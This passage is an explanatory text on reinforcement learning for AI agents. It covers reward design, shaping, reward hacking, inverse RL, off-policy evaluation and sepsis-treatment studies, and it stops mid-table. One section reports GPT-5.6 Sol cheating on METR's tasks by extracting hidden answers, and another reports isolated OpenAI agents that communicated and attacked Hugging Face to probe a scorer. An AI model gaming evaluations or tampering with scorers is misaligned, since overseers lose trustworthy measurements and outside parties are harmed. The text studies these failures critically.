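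Developers have also changed how they assemble agents. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a company trains separate specialists, using a good deal of reinforcement learning, and then teaches a single model to match them on text that it generates itself. Kimi K3 combined nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. A specialist's probabilities provide a target for every token, so this last stage does not depend on one final score, although training the specialists still does.

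### Is it still a Markov decision process?

Samineni and colleagues argue that the token-level MDP is hardly a decision process, because its states are just the agent's past actions strung together and the final reward is spread evenly over those actions. The problem could therefore be treated as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the complete answer as a single action. They show that, under these assumptions, GRPO comes close to a form of supervised learning in which the model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and the model learns to imitate the right ones and avoid the wrong ones. In their experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, this simpler method performed about as well as GRPO.

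The derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that the clipping limits don't bind. That seems reasonable for DeepSeek's settings, since the penalty weight was tiny and the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used ε = 10. But the argument is weaker for agents with tools, because their next state includes what the tool returned as well as their own actions. For those agents, it is still fair to criticize the even spreading of credit.

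*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues the opposite, that each reasoning problem is an MDP and that adding problems changes only the starting states and the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the states, actions, reward and stopping rule as design choices. A contextual bandit is itself a one-step MDP, so the two sides disagree more about how much of the formalism the training uses than about whether the formalism is correct.

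Defenders of the MDP are right that training doesn't require anyone to write down the states or transition probabilities, since reinforcement learning needs only sampled transitions. For a software agent, the designer supplies starting tasks, working copies of the tools and a checker, and the tools produce the transitions.

The designer loses most of the checks that worked for the pump. There is no optimal value to compare with, no break-even replacement cost, and no list of states to check for omissions. Deployment makes this worse, because people use these agents for cases that nobody anticipated, and a high average reward on the training tasks is little evidence of how an agent will handle them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe applications built around agents that handle situations "not enumerated at design time". They propose enforcing limits from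 outside the agent, with points where execution pauses for a person's permission.

### The training reward and the agent's goal

In policy-gradient training, the reward only determines the size and direction of each adjustment to the network, so changing the checker after training has no effect on the finished agent. Saying that the agent wants the reward can therefore be misleading. An agent that plans from a written model uses the reward function whenever it computes a policy. If the price of a replacement pump falls from 50 to 10, the manager changes one number and runs value iteration again, and the new policy is to run the pump to failure. With the trained agent, the manager could mention the new price in the prompt, but whether the agent then acts differently depends on what it learned about such prompts.

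Training also can't distinguish between two rules that lead to the same actions during training. Suppose that in the simulator an amber light comes on whenever a pump is Worn. "Service when Worn" and "service when the light is amber" earn the same reward, and the agent may have learned either. At a site where the light is broken, the first rule is still worth 77.1 starting from a Good pump. The second never services the pump, so it is the run-to-failure policy, worth 40.1.

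This can happen even if the designer wrote the right reward, so it differs from reward hacking. It wouldn't arise with a small table and enough visits to every state, because the agent would learn the right action for a Worn pump with a dead light separately. But training covers only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible states, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Its behaviour in the remaining states depends on how the network generalises, which the reward does not determine. The designer has to test cases in which the plausible rules lead to different actions, for example by disconnecting the light on a Worn pump and checking whether the agent still books the service.

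## Writing the reward, and what happens when it is wrong

The agent that followed the amber light learned the wrong rule from a correct reward, but often the reward itself is wrong. An MDP ranks sequences of events only by their discounted sums of rewards, so the designer has to express everything they care about as one number per step. If the reward leaves out the noise of a night-time repair, the agent ignores that noise when choosing what to do. If the reward includes it, somebody has to decide how much pumping an hour of quiet is worth. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

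### Whether one number can express a goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking has to satisfy five axioms:

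- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
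- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A designer could already define a step's reward as the utility it adds, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. In symbols, it requires

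u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Then u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which has the same form as the return, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. Their discount factor can vary from step to step, but the pump's is fixed. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards, with no discount factor, needs a further axiom.

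Some reasonable goals fail the test. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Suppose, similarly, that two manufacturers sell parts for both servicing and replacing the pump, and the manager doesn't mind which one the agent buys from as long as it always uses the same one. If "always A" and "always B" are both optimal, then in each state both purchases have the highest action value. A policy that buys from A for service and from B for replacement is therefore also optimal, even though the manager wanted to rule it out.

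This goal violates the fifth axiom, under which an earlier purchase can multiply her preference by a positive factor but can't reverse it. She prefers A after buying from A and B after buying from B. Recording the last manufacturer in the state and penalizing switches in the reward fixes the problem.

For a finite environment, a linear programme can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran it on 200 random tasks per setting, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. The exact proportions matter little, because random sets of acceptable policies may not resemble what people want. Designers can make more use of their proof that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. For example, a reward that works at one pumping station may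 need rewriting for another.

### The dispute over a single scale

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a scalar reward rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Completeness requires a person to either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them, but someone who can't say whether justice matters more than mercy has no preference and isn't indifferent either.

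Firm limits cause a different problem. Suppose the manager wants as much income as possible but accepts at most a 10% chance of a flood. She prefers plan A, which earns 50 with a 5% chance of a flood, to plan B, which earns 80 with a 20% chance. Now mix each plan, by a coin toss, with shutting the pump down, which earns nothing and never causes a flood. The mixture with A earns 25 on average and the mixture with B earns 40. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the mixture with B, and this reversal violates independence. (A designer can keep such a limit separate from the reward, as a constraint.)

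Risk aversion can also break the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk or requirements about what must remain possible.

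The two sides disagree more about which goals a designer may reasonably have than about the mathematics. Enlarging the state often solves the problem of missing history, but it doesn't help when the manager hasn't settled how to rank floods against income. If the designer then writes the reward as a single number, he or she chooses that ranking for the manager, perhaps without noticing.

### A replacement recorded at 5

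Even if a correct reward exists, the designer may write a different one. Suppose she takes the replacement cost of 5 from a parts catalogue, but a failure costs 50, including labour, lost output and water damage. The other numbers stay the same. The table shows how the value of a Good pump depends on how often the agent services a Worn one.

| Chance of servicing a Worn pump each week | Value at the recorded cost of 5 | Value at the true cost of 50 |
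|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 50% | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| 0% | 85.0 | 40.1 |

Running the pump to failure is best at the recorded cost, but it lowers the true value from 77.1 to 40.1. Starting from Good, the discounted number of replacements under this policy is almost exactly one, and the recorded cost of each replacement is 45 too low.

Better optimisation won't correct the error. Value iteration, policy iteration and the linear programme all take the cost as given and compute the same harmful policy. As a learner moves from the first row of the table to the last, its recorded return rises at every step while its true return falls. This looks like success on a dashboard of recorded rewards, so the designer has to compare the rewards with something outside the model, such as the repair invoices.

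The reward doesn't have to be exact, though. Any recorded cost above the break-even point of about 12.9 leads to the same policy as the true 50.

### Adding hints safely

A correct reward can still be hard to learn from. In the earlier Q-learning example, the first breakdown made running a Worn pump look better because the penalty came one step later. Designers often add extra rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping, but a careless hint can change the goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 16 for each service. Servicing a Good pump then earns a reward of 11, while running it earns 10, so the best policy is to service it every week instead of running it. That policy has a value of 110 with the bonus included, but −50 under the original reward.

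Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that can't do this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies then stay the same. To see why, add up the discounted hints along a course of events:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

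The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every action value in a state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the order of the actions stays the same. (If the task ends, the final state should have a potential of zero, so that nothing is left over there.)

For the pump, Φ could be −50 for Failed and 0 for Good and Worn. A failure would then add a hint of 0.9 × (−50) = −45 in the week it happens, and the replacement step would add a hint of +50, which cancels the replacement cost of 50. Together, the hints move the cost one step earlier. In the Q-learning example, the first breakdown would change the entry for running a Worn pump from 0 to −17.5 instead of to 5, so service would already look better.

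*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with discounting, hints need not add up to zero around a loop, although people sometimes explain the theorem that way. If the manager could leave a Failed pump standing, this potential would add 5 for every week of waiting. The agent would still gain nothing by waiting, because with discounting, 5 a week forever is worth 50 in total, exactly what it gets by replacing the pump at once.

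Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any hint that depends on the transition but doesn't have this form makes the agent choose a suboptimal policy for some transition probabilities and rewards. Such a hint can still be harmless in a particular problem, as a bonus for servicing the pump is if it is below 15. But the designer can know this only after solving the model, and then the agent no longer needs a hint.

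Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can get the same updates without hints by starting each entry of the Q-learning table at the potential of its state. Extensions need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method for turning any hint into a potential looked safe until other researchers showed in 2022 that it could change the optimal policy. Even a safe hint preserves a wrong goal. With the replacement recorded at 5, a shaped agent still runs the pump to failure, and probably learns to do so sooner.

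### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the written reward by behaviour that the designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the written one, known as the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

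J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one, though it may score them equally. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable.

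If policies can be stochastic, meaning they can choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes to a stochastic policy can shift those frequencies in any direction the transition probabilities allow. If two such sums rank policies differently, and neither is the same for every policy, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

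This standard is very strict. If the designer records the replacement cost as 20, the agent still finds the best policy. But running to failure is now worth 70 under the proxy and 40 under the true reward, while a policy that services every Worn pump and needlessly services 15% of Good ones is worth about 61 under both. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is hackable, even though an agent that optimises fully will never choose either. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking.

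*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as current practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for commuting time in ordinary traffic. Hacking occurs if the policy that optimises such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

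### Why a good correlation fails

A strong correlation between the two rewards offers little protection. For example, the base policy might be that of a manager who services every Worn pump. Her pumps never fail, so failure costs of 5 and 50 give identical rewards at every step in her records, and the correlation is 1. The optimiser then switches to running Worn pumps because that scores higher, which leads to failure, the one state where the two rewards differ.

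*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with learned rewards. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Chance errors make this worse, because the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates probably owes part of its lead to an error in its favour. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies agree that the gap between score and quality widens as optimisation gets stronger.

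Pan and colleagues wrote deliberately imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five, according to Skalse and colleagues. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on preferences. In all four settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy. Penalising the agent for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy improved the true reward in every setting. The usual penalty in preference training compares only the probabilities of actions, but a small change in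 those probabilities can lead to very different states.

Such a penalty would keep the agent servicing the pump, because the manager's records contain no breakdowns. But if current practice were to run every pump until it failed, the records would contain no services, and the same penalty would stop the agent from trying one. The penalty preserves what people already do well, but it also discourages improvements they have never tried. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

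### Two cases from 2026

In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

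| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The three rows differ only in the scoring rule; the model and its attempts are the same. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so the highest figure probably reflects the test's weaknesses more than the model's ability. The lowest figure is also flawed, because it excludes only the cheating that METR detected.

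METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they could not pass honestly.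 The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The definition of an MDP fixes the reward function, so the agent can't alter it. In practice, a program computes the reward. That program is part of the environment, so the agent may be able to study it or interfere with it. Skalse and colleagues treat such interference, called reward tampering, as a special case of reward hacking. A written reward could in principle penalise tampering, but only if the state records that it has happened.

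Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than behaviour alone. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so the findings can't show how training produced this behaviour. They still support two precautions that take little effort. Designers should check that every task has an honest solution and keep the scorer where the agent can't reach it.

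### Learning the reward from behaviour

If designers write rewards badly, an agent may be able to learn a reward from people instead. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. Rust did this in 1987 when he estimated Zurcher's costs from Zurcher's engine replacements.

Rewards are hard to infer from behaviour because many different rewards explain the same actions. Economists call this an identification problem, and Rawat describes identification as the defining challenge of econometrics. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a potential-based hint. Two learned rewards can therefore look different yet recommend the same actions, so a designer shouldn't treat the numbers as measures of what each outcome is worth.

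*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that the importance of this ambiguity depends on how the designer will use the reward. Suppose the log shows a manager who services every Worn pump. If the other numbers are known, any replacement cost above 12.9 is consistent with her choices, and an agent that infers a cost of 15 will copy her perfectly. If the price of a service then rises from 5 to 20, the break-even replacement cost rises to about 36, so the agent starts running pumps to failure. If the true replacement cost is 50, the agent's policy is worth 40.1, whereas continuing to service would be worth 54.2.

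Watching her under different conditions narrows the range. If she still services Worn pumps at a price of 20 but stops at 30, the replacement cost must be between about 36 and 51. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general framework for understanding why combining several tasks or kinds of data reduces ambiguity.

All of this assumes that the manager chooses well. If she runs Worn pumps out of neglect, the same method will assign breakdowns a low cost. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it. This defends their theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who has only the behaviour to learn from.

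### Asking people to compare

The designer can also ask the manager directly to compare two outcomes, the kind of comparison used to train reward models for language models. These comparisons can cover events that the log doesn't contain. If each service visit costs 5, and the manager would rather pay for eight visits than have one breakdown but would rather have the breakdown than pay for twelve, then a breakdown costs between 40 and 60. Her two answers give about as precise an estimate as watching her decisions through two price rises.

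Her answers depend on what she has in mind when she gives them. If she thinks of the part and forgets the basement, the learned cost will be too low, as it was in the catalogue. Rewards that people give during training raise another problem. Abel and colleagues cite a finding that such rewards tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on its latest action. A trainer might praise a clumsy agent for a service she would expect from a skilled one. The same step then earns different rewards at different times, which an MDP's reward function doesn't allow.

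Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deployment. They also wrote, in 2022, that hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. After METR's results with GPT-5.6 Sol, their recommendation looks better supported than their claim about avoiding hacking.

### Assistance games

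In the methods so far, the agent optimises a single reward as if it were certain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes two alternatives. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent both receive the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent therefore has a reason to learn from the person's actions and does not gain by deceiving the person about the results.

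Suppose the agent's settings give a replacement cost of 5, but that figure may cover only the part. The agent considers true costs of 5 and 50 equally likely, and it never sees the bills. Running to failure is worth 85.0 if the cost is 5 and 40.1 if it is 50, or 62.5 on average, while servicing is worth 77.1 in both cases. The agent therefore services the Worn pump, and would run it only if it were more than 82% sure that the cost was 5. If it could ask first and get a truthful answer, its expected value would rise to 81.1, so it should ask as long as the question costs less than about 4. The off-switch game applies the same kind of uncertainty to an agent that a person may want to stop.

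The result depends on the agent's starting beliefs and on how it interprets what people do. If its list of possible costs contains only 5 and 10, it will run the pump to failure however many times the manager sends a technician, because it can explain her decisions only as mistakes.

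## Testing a policy on past data before it acts

Off-policy evaluation uses records of other people's past decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. Hospitals and lenders have plenty of these records, and trying a new policy directly can be dangerous or slow for them. If a hospital tried an unproven dosing policy on its patients, some might die before anyone noticed a fault. A lender that relaxes its credit policy may wait years to find out which loans go bad. Direct trials are more reasonable when little is at stake. For example, a maintenance manager could try a new service policy on one spare pump and accept the cost if it fails.

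The main difficulty is that records show only what followed the action somebody took. A lender, for example, cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) studied a rare exception in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. For urinary tract infections, laboratories test the bacteria against several antibiotics, so the records also show whether the drugs the doctor did not prescribe would have worked. Researchers can therefore score any prescribing policy directly.

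### Reweighting the records

Suppose the designer wants to know how well a Worn pump does over two weeks if the agent keeps running it and replaces it only when it fails. The log comes from a manager who services half of her Worn pumps, chosen at random, and runs the rest. Importance sampling gives each recorded history a weight:

w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / μ(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Here π is the policy under test and μ is the policy that produced the log. A history gets more weight if π makes it more likely than μ does. The chance of a history also depends on the transition probabilities, but these are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the designer doesn't need to know them. The estimate is the average of each history's weight times its return.

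| What happened to a Worn pump | Records | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs, survives, runs again | 1 | 19 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| runs, survives, goes for service | 1 | 5.5 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| runs, fails, needs replacing | 2 | −35 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| goes for service, then runs | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The estimate is (4 × 19 + 2 × 2 × (−35)) / 8 = −8, which is the value we calculated earlier from the true probabilities. The plain average of the returns is −3.7, but that is the value of the manager's own policy.

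These eight records match the true probabilities exactly, but a real log would not. If one of the two failed pumps had survived and run again, the estimate would be 10.25, and running would look better than servicing, which is worth 4. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which would give 8.2. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows.

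### How the sample shrinks

Only three of the eight records have nonzero weight. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 64/24, or about 2.7. With ten decisions like these, only one history in 1,024 would match the new policy throughout, and its weight would be 1,024.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report an effective sample of only a few dozen for a treatment policy they evaluated on 3,855 patients. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time at each of 13 steps, for example, only about 37 of those patients would have treatment histories that matched the policy. Those patients are also unlikely to be typical of the rest.

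### Models and corrections

The designer can instead estimate the transition probabilities from the log and compute the new policy's value from the Bellman equation. In the log above, four Worn pumps ran in the first week and two failed, so the estimated chance of failure is 50% and the value is again −8. This model-based estimate uses every week in which a Worn pump ran, whatever the manager did afterwards, so it is usually less noisy. But errors in the model make the estimate wrong. If the chance of failure in the model is 20%, running appears to be worth 8.2.

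A doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the records to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, the designer computes for each history

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's values for the new policy and ρₜ is the ratio π/μ for that step alone. The estimate is the average of D₀.

With the faulty model, V̂ starts at 8.2. The four pumps that ran in the first week did, on average, 16.2 worse than predicted. They make up half the log and have a ratio of 2, so the average correction is −16.2 and the estimate is −8. The pump that went for service in the second week now contributes too, because its first week followed the new policy.

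The estimate is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right. With long histories, though, most products of ratios are zero, so the corrections are either very noisy or barely reduce the model's errors.

### Coverage and hidden causes

All these methods require coverage, meaning that the past data must include each action the new policy would take, in the states where it would take it. A lender that refuses every applicant below a fixed credit score has no repayment data on those applicants. It could create some coverage by approving small loans for a random few of them. If there are few enough states, counting how often each action occurs in each state is a reasonable check of coverage.

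The methods also assume that no hidden cause affected both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of all Worn pumps make a grinding noise, which the log doesn't record. A grinding pump that runs for another week fails 90% of the time and a quiet one 10%, so the average is still 50%. The manager listens for the noise and services 90% of the grinding pumps and 10% of the quiet ones. The Worn pumps that she runs are mostly quiet, and only 18% of them fail. From her log, running a Worn pump appears to be worth 9.3 over two weeks, but a policy that ran them all would get −8.

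Statisticians call this confounding. More records from the same manager would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do. The problem is serious in intensive care because sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so a careless analyst will conclude that the treatment kills them.

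### Pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning learns the policy itself from a fixed log. This makes poor coverage more dangerous, because the agent can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. Gottesman and colleagues found, for example, that policies learned from sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though there was almost no data on it.

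The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers an action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose a log has 100 records of servicing a Worn pump, with an average two-week return of 4, and two records of running it, where the pump happened to survive both times and the average return was 19. An agent that compares only the averages runs the pump. If the designer subtracts 30/√n from an average based on n records, servicing scores 4 − 3 = 1 and running scores 19 − 21.2 = −2.2, so the agent services the pump.

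A cruder version of pessimism forbids rare actions. Both versions discourage untried improvements, as does the penalty for departing from a base policy. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit, and expect learning from records to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Pessimism does not correct confounding, because the bias from confounding remains even as the log grows and the penalty shrinks.

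### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built an MDP from hospital records to recommend doses:

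- The data are 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at a Boston hospital. A separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American units served as the final test.
- The state is one of 750 clusters of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Death and discharge are two further states.
- The actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, each including zero.
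- A step is four hours, and a history covers up to 72 hours.
- The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The test database lacked 90-day survival, so survival to hospital discharge replaced it.
- The discount factor is 0.99.

The researchers counted transitions in 80% of the Boston records, left out any that occurred fewer than five times, and solved the model by policy iteration. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% to choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. The best of 500 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the separate database was an important safeguard.

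In that database, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

The figure of 84.5 is suspiciously high. Boston histories lasted about 14 steps, and at that length a policy that kept every patient alive would score about 87. If histories in the test database were similarly long, a score of 84.5 means that fewer than one patient in 50 would die under the policy, compared with the roughly one in six who did. Better dosing of two treatments is very unlikely to reduce deaths that much.

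To avoid weights of exactly zero, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and takes one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly, an action that differs from the recommendation gets about 1/2,400 of the weight it would get if it matched. The estimate therefore still depends almost entirely on patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at nearly every step, which may help to explain the figure.

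### Objections and replies

Gottesman and colleagues had raised the general problem some months earlier in a paper co-written by Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the researchers behind the AI Clinician. The paper used data on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, with similar states and the same 25 actions. Unweighted estimates had a spread many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. A model-based estimate was about 70, although with that study's discount factor, 50 would already have meant that nobody died. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors on a doubly robust estimate, but not on a weighted estimate that used no model.

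The policy also depended heavily on how the computer grouped the patients. With 100 clusters, changing just the random starting point of the clustering produced policies that agreed on only 26% of treatment choices, so a hospital could hardly explain to a patient why it used one policy and not another.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the published result, noting that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They argued that the evaluation ignores hard cases, because when the agent differs from the doctors on patients who are likely to die, those deaths count only against the doctors.

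Their other main criticism was of the four-hour step. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one step. The average then looks normal, so the agent may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the agent with one-hour steps, and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

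Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the re-run used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so it left out the decision whether to start treatment. They added that one patient's chart proves little. These are good answers to the re-run. They conceded that four-hour time steps are "quite coarse" but defended the survival reward, arguing that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can make long-term survival worse.

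They were less convincing about the policy of giving no drugs. They explained that its score comes only from the healthiest patients, because the estimator discards everyone who received a drug. They argued that the learned policy doesn't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. But that argument rules out only a bias towards untreated patients. The learned policy's score also comes from a selected group, and nobody has shown that the group is representative.

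Komorowski and colleagues' simulation check also can't confirm their model's predictions for treatments the doctors seldom chose. It shows only that the model predicted a mortality of 22.5% under the doctors' policy, which matches the records. In 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

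### The 2025 vasopressin study

Later retrospective studies kept much of this design. For example, *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) applied Q-learning to records from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals, again with four-hour steps and 25 actions.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), tests an agent that decides each hour whether to add vasopressin to a patient's treatment. Patients in septic shock usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the norepinephrine dose. The agent learned from data on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the main test used data on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

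The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule's estimated value was higher than the doctors', and the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Two choices and five-day histories of hourly steps still leave plenty of room for disagreement. Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. The mortality result was also fragile:

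| Change to the analysis | Result for mortality |
|---|---|
| discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | odds ratio 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
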